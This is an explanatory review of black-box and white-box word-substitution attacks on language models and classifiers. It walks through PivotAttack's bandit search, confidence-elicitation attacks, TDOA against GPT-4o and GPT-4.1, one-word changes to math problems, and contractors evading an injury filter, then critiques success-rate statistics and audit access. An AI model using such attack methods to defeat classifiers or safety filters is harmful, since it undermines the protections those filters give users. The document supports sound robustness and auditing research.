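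The first adaptive attacks on large language models used methods built for smaller classifiers. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three families of open models, T5 (2020), OPT (2022) and Llama (2023), to classify texts. They then attacked each model in a white-box test, using its gradients to choose synonyms.

The attack's success depended more on the model's family than on its size. Among full film reviews that each model had classified correctly, the attack succeeded on 66.0% for T5 with 11 billion parameters, but on only 15.0% for OPT and 13.0% for Llama, both with 13 billion. Larger models were often harder to attack, but on sentences from film reviews, the success rate against OPT rose from 10.4% at 6.7 billion parameters to 18.5% at 13 billion.

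On news stories, larger versions of T5 were much harder to fool with word substitutions. For the smallest version, the substitutions turned 58.1% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Yang, Meng and colleagues give 15.3% for the largest version, but its accuracy fell only from 92.1% to 84.7%, which makes the true rate about 8%.

### Finding the words that hold an answer in place

PivotAttack, the hard-label attack by Liang and colleagues, starts with the original text and looks for a small group of words that keeps the model's answer in place. In one film-review phrase, for example, the model's answer depended mostly on "great" and "character". The attack works as follows:

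1. Take a candidate group of words, hide a random selection of the other words, and ask the model for its answer.
2. Repeat this to estimate how often the answer stays the same while the group is intact.
3. Begin with single words and add one word at a time to the best group, until the answer stays the same at least 85% of the time.
4. Replace the words in that group with close neighbours among adjusted word vectors, up to 50 for each word.

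Each query in the second step returns only "same" or "different", but the average over several queries works like a score. The algorithm has to decide how to divide the queries between the candidates. Liang and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing which of several slot machines with unknown odds to play next. Each group of words is a machine, and a win is an answer that stays the same. The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each group's odds and uses its next queries on the groups that are hardest to tell apart. This search can use up to 80 of the 100 queries allowed for each text.

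With the settings used, the algorithm is guaranteed only a 15% chance of choosing a group whose retention rate, which lies between 0 and 1, is within 0.9 of the best. This mathematical guarantee is almost meaningless, so the method has to be judged by its results, which are modest. Against an older network, it succeeded on 50.6% of film-review sentences, compared with 46% when Liang and colleagues chose the group at random.

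They also attacked two small language models, Qwen2.5 (2024, 1.5 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (2025, 1 billion). "Zero-shot" means the model had only a prompt and no training for the task. Each cell gives the model's accuracy on the unaltered texts, then PivotAttack's success rate with 100 queries.

| Texts | Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Gemma 3, zero-shot | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
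| Yahoo questions | 23.7% / 93.5% | 64.0% / 46.2% | 19.6% / 88.7% | 79.1% / 39.7% |
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 79.7% / 44.1% | 97.0% / 32.1% | 71.5% / 62.2% | 85.0% / 47.5% |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 85.3% / 52.6% | 95.8% / 29.6% | 61.0% / 54.6% | 98.6% / 30.6% |
| Business reviews | 89.0% / 16.1% | 98.3% / 3.9% | 81.7% / 39.8% | 96.5% / 9.7% |
| Amazon reviews | 88.5% / 21.8% | 97.1% / 6.5% | 79.7% / 34.9% | 94.2% / 15.5% |

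Before the attack, zero-shot Qwen2.5 assigned only 23.7% of the Yahoo questions to the correct topic out of ten, so the 93.5% success rate can't mean that the attack turned 93.5% of all the texts from right to wrong. Liang and colleagues define an attack as successful when the answer changes, but elsewhere they describe the success rate as the share of texts "successfully misclassified". It isn't clear how they treated texts that the model had already misclassified.

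The success rate may include texts that the model got wrong before the attack. For all eight models and all five sets of texts, even the weakest attack has a success rate above the share of texts that the model originally got wrong. Including those texts would produce this pattern, but it could also occur because weak models are easy to attack. If they were included, PivotAttack's 93.5% success rate against zero-shot Qwen2.5 contains the 76.3% of texts that the model already had wrong. The attack then flipped the other 17.2%, which is about 73% of the 23.7% that the model had right. For the fine-tuned version, it flipped 10.2% of all texts, so its success rate on the 64.0% that the model had right would be about 16% instead of 46.2%.

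Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 lowered the attack's published success rate on all five sets of texts. If that rate includes texts the model already got wrong before the attack, the improvement holds for only four of the sets. On the MR sentences, the attack would have flipped about 30% of the correct answers both before and after fine-tuning. The benefit on the other sets doesn't contradict the finding of Wang, Ma and colleagues that fine-tuning tended to reduce robustness. They studied general training to make a model a better assistant, whereas Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on the same narrow task on which they then attacked it. The fine-tuned model was also harder to attack than BERT on four of the five sets.

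### Asking the model how sure it is

A tester who can't see a model's scores may still be able to estimate them by asking the model how confident it is. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) describes an attack based on this idea and tests it on two 2024 models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. The attack first asks the model for several guesses at the label, usually 20. It then asks how confident the model is in each guess, on a five-word scale from "lowest" to "highest", and converts the words into points from 1 to 5. If the guesses of "positive" total 60 points and those of "negative" total 20, the estimated score for positive is about 75%.

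The attack uses this estimated score to search greedily. It picks up to five words at random, tries synonyms for each, and keeps any that lower the score for the current label. Formento and colleagues set the temperature close to 0, so random variation should have had little effect. The last column of the table gives the best result among three other attacks that use only the model's chosen answer.

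| Model and texts | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Success rate | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, film-review sentences | 90.6% | 72.7% | 19.7% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3, news | 61.6% | 43.1% | 30.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3, yes-or-no questions | 60.2% | 32.7% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Mistral, film-review sentences | 87.9% | 71.8% | 17.9% | 16.1% |
| Mistral, news | 66.0% | 40.8% | 38.3% | 26.4% |
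| Mistral, yes-or-no questions | 59.9% | 36.2% | 39.3% | 31.0% |

Asking for confidence helped on every task. It also used fewer queries. With Llama 3, a successful attack on a film-review sentence took about 26 queries on average, compared with 83 for the best other attack.

The attack succeeded most often on the yes-or-no questions, but those results are the least informative. The questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, need several steps of reasoning, and both models got only about 60% right, when guessing would get about half. Many of their correct answers were probably lucky, and a lucky answer is easy to change. The models' stated confidence was also least reliable on these questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Llama 3's confidence scored 0.66 on them and 0.97 on film reviews. The attack's higher success rate on these questions is therefore unlikely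 to be due to better guidance from the models' confidence.

An example from the film reviews shows that validity is still a problem. Two substitutions turned "a refreshingly serious look at young women" into "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama 3 changed its answer from positive to negative. Formento and colleagues still count positive as the correct label. But "refreshingly" was the clearest word of praise in the original sentence, and "blithely" suggests carelessness, so a reader might well judge the new sentence negative too.

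### GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

Wang, Liang and colleagues attacked two much stronger commercial models, GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from 2025, whose sizes OpenAI has not disclosed. Their attack, TDOA, does most of its searching on a small stand-in model. The target first labels 50 texts. TDOA sorts these texts and their labels into three broad groups and trains the stand-in to predict a text's group. It then replaces words in a text until the stand-in's prediction changes or the text becomes too different from the original, and sends the altered text to the target. TDOA-1 sends one altered version of each text, while TDOA-5 sends five and succeeds if any of them changes the target's answer.

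Sorting labels into broad groups handles replies outside the list, since "happy" and "joy" should fall into the same group. This helps the attack choose its words, but the success rate still counts any difference between the target's two answers as a success.

| Attack | GPT-4o, emotions | GPT-4.1, emotions | GPT-4o, film reviews | GPT-4.1, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDOA-1 | 40.8% | 50.3% | 32.0% | 50.8% |
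| TDOA-5 | 63.7% | 75.2% | 56.1% | 80.7% |
| Confidence elicitation | 58.0% | 60.3% | 55.6% | 66.8% |
| LimeAttack | 23.1% | 24.9% | 31.1% | 30.5% |

TDOA-5 changed GPT-4.1's label for 80.7% of film reviews, but this does not mean that GPT-4.1 misjudged all of them. The reviews have five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive", so a change from "negative" to "very negative" counts as a success, though many people would hesitate between those two labels. Wang, Liang and colleagues also don't report either model's accuracy on the unaltered reviews, so some of the changes may have corrected a mistake.

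The paper also reports no reruns of the unaltered texts. Suppose GPT-4.1 gave a different label on 10% of identical calls, which is possible with such closely related labels. The apparent success rate would then be 10% after one call and 41% after five, without any change of wording. The real rate of variation could be much lower, but the gap between TDOA-1 and TDOA-5 is hard to interpret without knowing it.

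Some of the comparisons with other attacks are also doubtful. For GPT-4.1, two of these attacks, HQA and Leap, have exactly the same success rate, similarity and number of queries on emotions as on film reviews, probably because of a copying error.

Wang, Liang and colleagues also tested a simple defence, in which GPT-4o paraphrases each text before the target classifies it. On emotions, this cut TDOA-1's success rate from 40.8% to 21.4% against GPT-4o and from 50.3% to 36.0% against GPT-4.1. Paraphrasing the unaltered texts too would have been a useful control, since it would show how often these labels stay the same after ordinary rewording.

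### One changed word in a mathematics problem

Mathematics problems avoid some of these difficulties because most have a single correct answer that a program can check. *MSCR* (Sun, Dai and Ye, 2026) attacked 12 open models by changing one word at a time in problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH500, a harder set. Each word's possible substitutes come from the attacked model's own word vectors, from WordNet and from BERT's predictions. The attack goes through the words in turn, tries each substitute, and stops at the first wrong answer. A second language model then confirms that the answer is wrong.

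Sun and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o, on the questions altered for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They kept these rewrites fixed rather than adapting them to either OpenAI model.

| Model and year | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH500, before | MATH500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion (2024) | 85.9% | 36.0% | 76.2% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion (2024) | 83.0% | 47.7% | 30.6% | 6.6% |
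| Llama 3, 70 billion (2024) | 93.9% | 65.4% | 57.6% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32 billion (2025) | 94.4% | 75.6% | 93.0% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion (2025) | 98.1% | 77.8% | 92.0% | 75.0% |
| o3 (2025), fixed rewrites | 97.4% | 81.5% | 98.2% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o (2024), fixed rewrites | 96.3% | 79.1% | 76.0% | 68.2% |

In *MSCR*, every model lost accuracy, and larger models within a family generally lost less. But the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, so their answers to the same question could vary, and the attack kept trying until it got a wrong answer. *MSCR* does not report giving the models as many attempts at the unaltered questions, and chance alone could produce a drop as large as Gemma 3's.

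Suppose that a model has a 3% chance of answering wrongly on each call for one GSM8K question in five, and always gets the rest right. Its average accuracy would be 99.4%. A 35-word question with three substitutes per word allows 105 attempts, and on each unstable question the model would have a 96% chance of giving at least one wrong answer across those attempts. The attack would therefore appear to succeed on about 19% of all questions, even though no substitution affected the model's accuracy. The actual figure for Gemma 3 was 20.7% of the questions it first answered correctly.

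Sun and colleagues ran each test three times and found that Gemma 3's clean accuracy on GSM8K varied by only about 0.1 points. That doesn't rule out this explanation, because average accuracy can be very steady even if many individual answers change between runs. In the example above, accuracy over the 1,319 questions in GSM8K would vary by only about 0.2 points between runs, because the occasional errors would fall on different questions and nearly cancel out.

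The nine examples in the paper's appendix add to the doubt. In four of them, the only change is a changed capital letter or an added underscore, such as "carla" for "Carla". These are fair tests of robustness, though not of synonyms, and they are also the kind of change one would expect to find next to a random error. In another example, "less than" became "less Ethan".

One substitution changed the correct answer. In the original problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. The value rises by $120,000 to $200,000, so the profit is $70,000. The attack replaced "by 150%" with "to 150%", which makes the house worth $120,000 and means Josh loses $10,000. Gemma 3 answered $65,000, which is wrong on either wording. A model that solved the new problem correctly would also have failed the test, because the recorded answer was still $70,000.

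Answers also became longer after the attack. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 wrote 882 tokens on average for the altered GSM8K questions, compared with 412 for the originals. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that small changes make models reason inefficiently. The extra length could also result from selection, since a search for wrong answers will tend to pick out long, confused attempts.

The results for o3 and GPT-4o are harder to attribute to chance, because neither model was the target of the repeated search. The attack on Gemma 3 succeeded on about 20 of every 100 GSM8K questions, and o3's accuracy then fell by 16 points and GPT-4o's by 17. If the other questions went to these models in their original wording, o3 must have failed on nearly 80% of the altered ones and GPT-4o on about 85%. A stray capital letter would be unlikely to make three different models fail so consistently.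 Changes like "to 150%" easily would, because a model that answers the new question correctly is marked wrong for not matching the recorded answer. On MATH500, where the same calculation gives failure rates of 40% and 46%, invalid questions may account for less of the drop.

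## What black-box results can and cannot establish

A tester who can only send queries to a model can prove that it makes a particular mistake and estimate how often it fails on randomly altered texts. Proving that it never fails is much harder, unless the permitted set is small. The table lists five conclusions testers may want to draw and the evidence each requires.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed | Can queries alone provide it? |
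|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | One permitted version with a wrong answer, confirmed by repeated calls and by readers | Yes |
| Failures are this common | Random draws from a stated distribution, with an interval | Yes |
| One model is more robust than another | The same texts, permitted set and budget, with each model attacked directly | Yes, for the attacks and budget used |
| No failure exists | A test of every permitted version, or a certificate | Only for small sets, or for a smoothed vote |
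| This is why it fails | Controlled changes of wording, and usually the weights or training data as well | Only in part |

### Showing that a failure exists

Suppose a bank's filter blocks a chatbot reply that tells a customer to "move" savings into shares, but allows the same reply with "shift" instead of "move". One such pair is enough to prove that the filter failed, if the tester has ruled out chance and confirmed that the correct decision is the same for both replies.

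To rule out chance, the tester sends each reply ten more times. The first results don't count toward the ten, because the tester picked this pair for its surprising first result. If the filter blocks the reply with "move" every time and passes the one with "shift" every time, the wording almost certainly matters. If the wording made no difference, the probability of this result would be at most 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. Readers then confirm that both replies give financial advice.

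### Estimating how common failures are

To measure how common failures are, the tester draws versions at random from a stated distribution. If a share p of the versions fail, the chance that n independent draws all pass is

(1 − p)^n

Suppose 300 draws produce no failures. Setting (1 − p)^300 equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the true failure rate were 1% or higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 random draws would be less than 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of draws, so 3,000 draws without a failure lower it to about 0.1%.

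A 1% limit still allows many failures. The 40-word text from earlier has 5,108,801 versions with up to three replaced words, so about 50,000 of them could be damaging. If exactly one version fails, 300 draws have a 300 / 5,108,801 chance of finding it, or about 0.006%. A tester would need to try about 4.85 million different versions to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The choice of distribution also matters. If every version is equally likely, 99% of the draws will have three replaced words, because there are far more versions of that kind. Only 320 versions have a single replaced word, and 300 draws have a 2% chance of including any of them. A tester who cares about single swaps should test all 320 separately.

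The limit also applies only to the text that the tester altered. Testing one random version of each of 300 randomly chosen texts would instead give a limit on the average failure rate across texts of that kind.

An unsuccessful attack doesn't provide this kind of limit, even after 300 queries, because it doesn't draw them at random from the permitted set.

### Average and worst cases

A model can have a low average failure rate and still have low worst-case accuracy. For example, two models might be tested on 1,000 texts, each with 5,108,801 permitted versions. Model A fails on exactly one version of every text, so its average failure rate is about 0.00002%, but its worst-case accuracy is 0%. Model B fails on half the versions of 100 texts and never fails on the other 900, so its average failure rate is 5% and its worst-case accuracy is 90%.

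Model A is much better for people who choose their words without trying to cause an error, while Model B is better against an attacker who can search without limit. Most real attackers are in between. If 1% of versions fail, an attacker who tries 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding a damaging one, by the same formula as before. A 1% failure rate might be acceptable for a filter that checks a bank's own chatbot, but not for one that spammers can test repeatedly.

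An early attempt at very high reliability ran into this problem. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier with 304 million parameters to block any sentence that would add an injury to a story. They set it to block sentences with an injury score above about 0.2%, which also blocked about a quarter of the harmless sentences. They then tested four versions on 100,033 ordinary story excerpts. Each version missed only two or three of the 2,447 excerpts that contained an injury.

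Contractors then tried to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss, using a word-substitution tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. The replacements didn't have to be synonyms, as long as the finished text still described an injury. The highlighting used gradients, so the test was not purely black-box.

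The table gives the average time taken to find a failure before and after Ziegler and colleagues trained the classifier on earlier successful attacks.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After this training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The training doubled the time people needed to find a failure, but they could still find one in under half an hour. The test on ordinary excerpts showed neither the improvement nor the remaining weakness, because the classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries both before and after the training.

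A random sample large enough to distinguish the two classifiers' miss rates would have been very expensive. With 2 misses in 2,447, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 0.01% to 0.30%, and with 3 misses it runs from 0.03% to 0.36%. For an 80% chance of telling those two rates apart using separate samples, each classifier would need about 96,000 excerpts with injuries. Only 2.4% of the excerpts had one, so people would have to label about 4 million excerpts per classifier. The time people take to find a failure is a more practical measure for such a reliable system, although it depends on their skill.

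### Comparing two models

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. By analogy, a new medical treatment isn't shown to be better if more of its patients were alive after two years than were alive after three years on the old one. The paper is mainly about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, but it is easy to make the same mistake with word substitutions.

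A more robust model can look worse if the attack gets more tries per text against it. Suppose each random version of a text has a 2% chance of causing an error in model A and a 5% chance in model B. An attack with 50 tries per text succeeds on 64% of texts against A, while one with 10 tries succeeds on 40% against B. With 10 tries against each model, the rates are 18% for A and 40% for B.

Even when two models are tested with the same number of tries per text, their ranking can depend on that number. Suppose model C fails on every version of 15% of texts and never on the rest, so the attack's success rate is always 15%. If the rate for model A is 10% after five tries and 33% after 20, A looks more robust than C at five tries but less robust at 20. The tester should therefore report results for several numbers of tries.

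When models differ in clean accuracy, ranking them by attack success rate can also give the reverse of ranking them by accuracy under attack. Suppose an attack lowers one model's accuracy from 90% to 63% and another's from 60% to 48%. The attack's success rates are 30% and 20%, so the second model seems more robust, but the first still gets more texts right under attack. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) shows this problem in a comparison of GPT-3.5 versions on film-review sentences. The newer version lost a smaller share of its accuracy in some tests, but it was less accurate than the older one on both the original and the altered sentences. Reporting both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack avoids this confusion.

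Invalid examples can also change which model appears more robust. If an attack succeeds on 50% of texts against one model and 40% against another, but readers accept only 60% of the successful examples against the first and 90% of those against the second, the corrected success rates are 30% and 36%.

A third model can also distort the comparison if the tester uses it to choose the examples. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took existing test sets and removed the examples that were easy for one model. They did this with each of 18 models in turn and scored all 18 on what was left. The models' ranking changed considerably depending on which one was used as the filter. Models built on the same base as the filtering model did especially badly.

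Part of the instability in the models' ranks was probably noise. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set of MultiNLI sentence pairs. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. When scores are that close together, a few answers can change a model's rank. The filtering also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the questions used to compare the models had no clear answer.

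Attacking one model and reusing the examples on another is a more extreme case. The first model gets every example wrong by construction, as happened when Ziegler and colleagues tested each classifier on texts that contractors had written to fool it. Nobody designed the examples to fool the second model. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first test a direct attack and the second a transfer attack, and comparing their results favours the second model. Using the earlier mathematics test to rank o3 above Gemma 3 would have this flaw, because the altered questions came from an attack on Gemma 3.

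A fairer test attacks each model directly, with the same texts, permitted set and budget, and uses more than one search method. Yoo and colleagues found that the best method also depends on the model under attack, so a model could look robust to a single method only because that method works poorly against it.

Using the same texts also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose attacks succeed on 60 of 200 texts against one model and 45 of 200 against another. If the texts were separate samples, the difference of 7.5 points would have a margin of error of about 8.6 points, so it could be chance. If the texts were the same and attacks succeeded against both models on 30 of them, then attacks succeeded against only the first model on 30 texts and only the second on 15. McNemar's test then gives 15² / 45 = 5, which is above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

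Even a careful comparison ranks models only against the attacks used. In the 2019 experiment on typing errors, one character-level network did slightly better than another against the HotFlip attack, but exhaustive testing found that its worst-case accuracy was 47 points lower.

### Ruling failures out

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. A word-substitution test can sometimes give a guarantee for a particular text, because each text has a finite number of permitted versions. If the tester runs every version, and the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the results prove whether any permitted substitution changes the model's answer for that text.

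Exhaustive testing works well for single swaps. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 texts of 40 words at random and runs all 321 versions of each, which costs about $6 on Claude Haiku 5.5. If the model gets every version right, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of such texts have any damaging one-word swap. Combining random sampling of texts with exhaustive testing of each one supports a far stronger claim than a low average failure rate does.

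When there are too many possible substitutions to test them all, a tester without the model's weights can at best certify a smoothed vote, which is the majority answer across randomly substituted versions of the input. A failed attack does not prove that no substitution would change the model's answer. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that text attacks could miss failures already known to exist.

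### Explaining a failure

Testers can use queries to identify which words cause an error. Consider the classifier that filed business stories under technology when they contained "online". A tester could make two copies of each of 200 business stories, adding "online" to one and an equally common word, such as "often", to the other. If "online" changes 60 labels to technology and "often" changes only 2, then "online" pushes the classifier towards technology.

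This result doesn't explain how the classifier came to treat the word that way. "Online" may have appeared mostly in technology stories during training, but the tester would need the training data to check. In a larger system, the tester may not even know which part failed. If a chatbot refuses a question after one word changes, the refusal may have come from the model or from a separate filter that blocked the question first.

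Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem because, as Casper and colleagues note, language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their answers. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With queries, the auditor can only collect examples and look for a pattern, but white-box access would also allow a check of whether the model's internal numbers reveal the user's politics. If they don't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's politics. Such methods are still imperfect, as the paper acknowledges, so having the weights doesn't guarantee an explanation either.

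### When the service changes

A company can replace the model behind a service without changing its name. Liu and colleagues sent the same clean and altered texts to two OpenAI models every week from late January 2024, as they report in the March 2026 version of their study. On 16 February, the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" switched from a version released in June 2023 to one released in January 2024.

That week, with instructions and no worked examples, accuracy fell on film-review sentences and two sets of sentence pairs, for both clean and altered texts. On a task about duplicate questions, both accuracies rose. GPT-4, which didn't switch versions, showed only small fluctuations, so the weekly testing itself was probably not the cause. Anyone who tested "gpt-3.5-turbo" on 15 February tested a model that customers could no longer get under that name two days later.

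Newer versions were not reliably better. Between the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, accuracy on unaltered film-review sentences fell from 87.4% to 18.9%, and accuracy with altered instructions fell from 55.6% to 3.8%. Guessing between the two labels would score about 50%, so misjudging the reviews can't alone explain the November version's results. Liu and colleagues found that its replies often didn't follow the required format. The November version was much better at resisting jailbreaks. Under one attack, it refused 56% of harmful requests, compared with 14% for the June version. A tester therefore can't assume that an improvement on one kind of test carries over to another.

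Some weaknesses persisted across model versions. Altered film-review sentences lowered the accuracy of three successive versions of GPT-4o by 30%, 29% and 32%. Only rerunning a test can show whether its results still hold.

The study is better evidence of how models change between versions than of how weak each model is. Its altered texts came from existing collections, built by attacking other models, and they include added characters and whole sentences as well as synonyms. The clean and altered texts also don't seem to be matched pairs. Several Llama models scored much higher on the altered film-review sentences than on the clean ones, which may only mean that the two collections have a different mix of labels. Comparing model versions on the same collection avoids that problem.

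### How much access an audit needs

An audit checks a system against a standard, such as a law or a company's own claims. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They object that it provides no guarantees or explanations, and that the results depend heavily on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. A developer who knows the test could also train the system to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw.

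The paper adds that white-box attacks find problems more efficiently, even in a system that the public will only query. This advantage is smaller for text than for images, because words can't change by tiny amounts, and the paper acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. It also recommends giving auditors access to documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, which would help them decide where to look.

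Companies worry that giving auditors access to a model's weights would expose their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through a controlled interface, or on the company's premises, without copying the weights. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors handle confidential data under legal duties.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make the best case for black-box testing. It examines the specific system people will use, which matters because the same training data or design can produce many models that behave differently. The tester sends a message and reads the reply, as most chatbot users do. The test covers the whole system, including any filters around the model. It can also be repeated on different companies' systems and on new versions with a changed design. Cen and Alur compare black-box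 testing to crash-testing a car, whereas access to the weights would let the auditor inspect every component as well.

The argument for testing the whole system end to end is strong for word substitutions. If a filter catches every message that would have fooled the model behind it, an attacker gains nothing from the model's weakness. But the filter may change, and an auditor who has never tested the model separately won't know how much the system relies on the filter.

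Black-box results may not reflect how a system behaves in practice, because a developer could recognise the auditor's queries and treat them differently, or replace the model after the audit. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they say that the results are guaranteed to reflect it. Auditors can make their queries harder to recognise by using ordinary customer accounts and unpublished texts.

The two papers mainly disagree about how often auditors need more than black-box access. Cen and Alur call it a minimum and agree that it is sometimes insufficient, for instance when a court needs to know what the developers intended. But they think full access is often unnecessary, partly because audits tailored to each system would be hard to repeat on a large scale. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the public needs a high level of scrutiny. Queries are enough to prove that a filter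 fails. The case for deeper access seems much stronger when auditors need to support a claim that a high-risk system is safe, because a black-box test that finds no failures leaves so many possible ones untested.

Cen and Alur also propose treating an audit as a statistical test whose starting assumption is a legal presumption. Suppose a rule requires a failure rate below 1%, and the auditor draws 300 random versions. If the law presumes that the system breaks the rule, the developer needs zero failures to prove compliance at the usual 5% level. If the law presumes that the system complies, the auditor needs at least seven failures to prove a breach. One to six failures prove neither compliance nor a breach, so the presumption decides the case. A larger sample would narrow that range relative to the number of draws.

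### What to report

Readers can judge a result only if they know how the tester got it, so Casper and colleagues ask auditors to disclose their access and methods. The table lists what a report on a word-substitution test should state, with an invented example for the bank's filter.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Texts and permitted set | 500 replies drawn at random from one month's records, with 8 listed substitutes per word and at most 2 words replaced |
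| Validity check | Three readers labelled every successful example without seeing the original, and 81 of 90 kept their label |
| Attack and access | Beam search with a beam of eight, using the filter's scores |
| Budget | Up to 1,000 queries per text |
| Model version | The dated version name, the full instructions, the temperature and the dates of the test |
| Repeats | Five new calls for each original and each successful example, counting only errors that appeared in at least four |
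| Result and interval | 450 of 500 correct before the attack, then valid failures on 81 of those 450, or 18%, with a 95% interval of 15% to 22% |

The report should also include the substitute list and the successful examples, unless they would help attackers, so that others can repeat the test on the next version of the model.

The interval in the last row accounts only for chance in which 500 replies the tester drew, not for damaging versions that the attack missed. The bank can therefore be fairly confident that at least 15% of the replies its filter normally gets right have a damaging version, but it can't conclude that at most 22% do.
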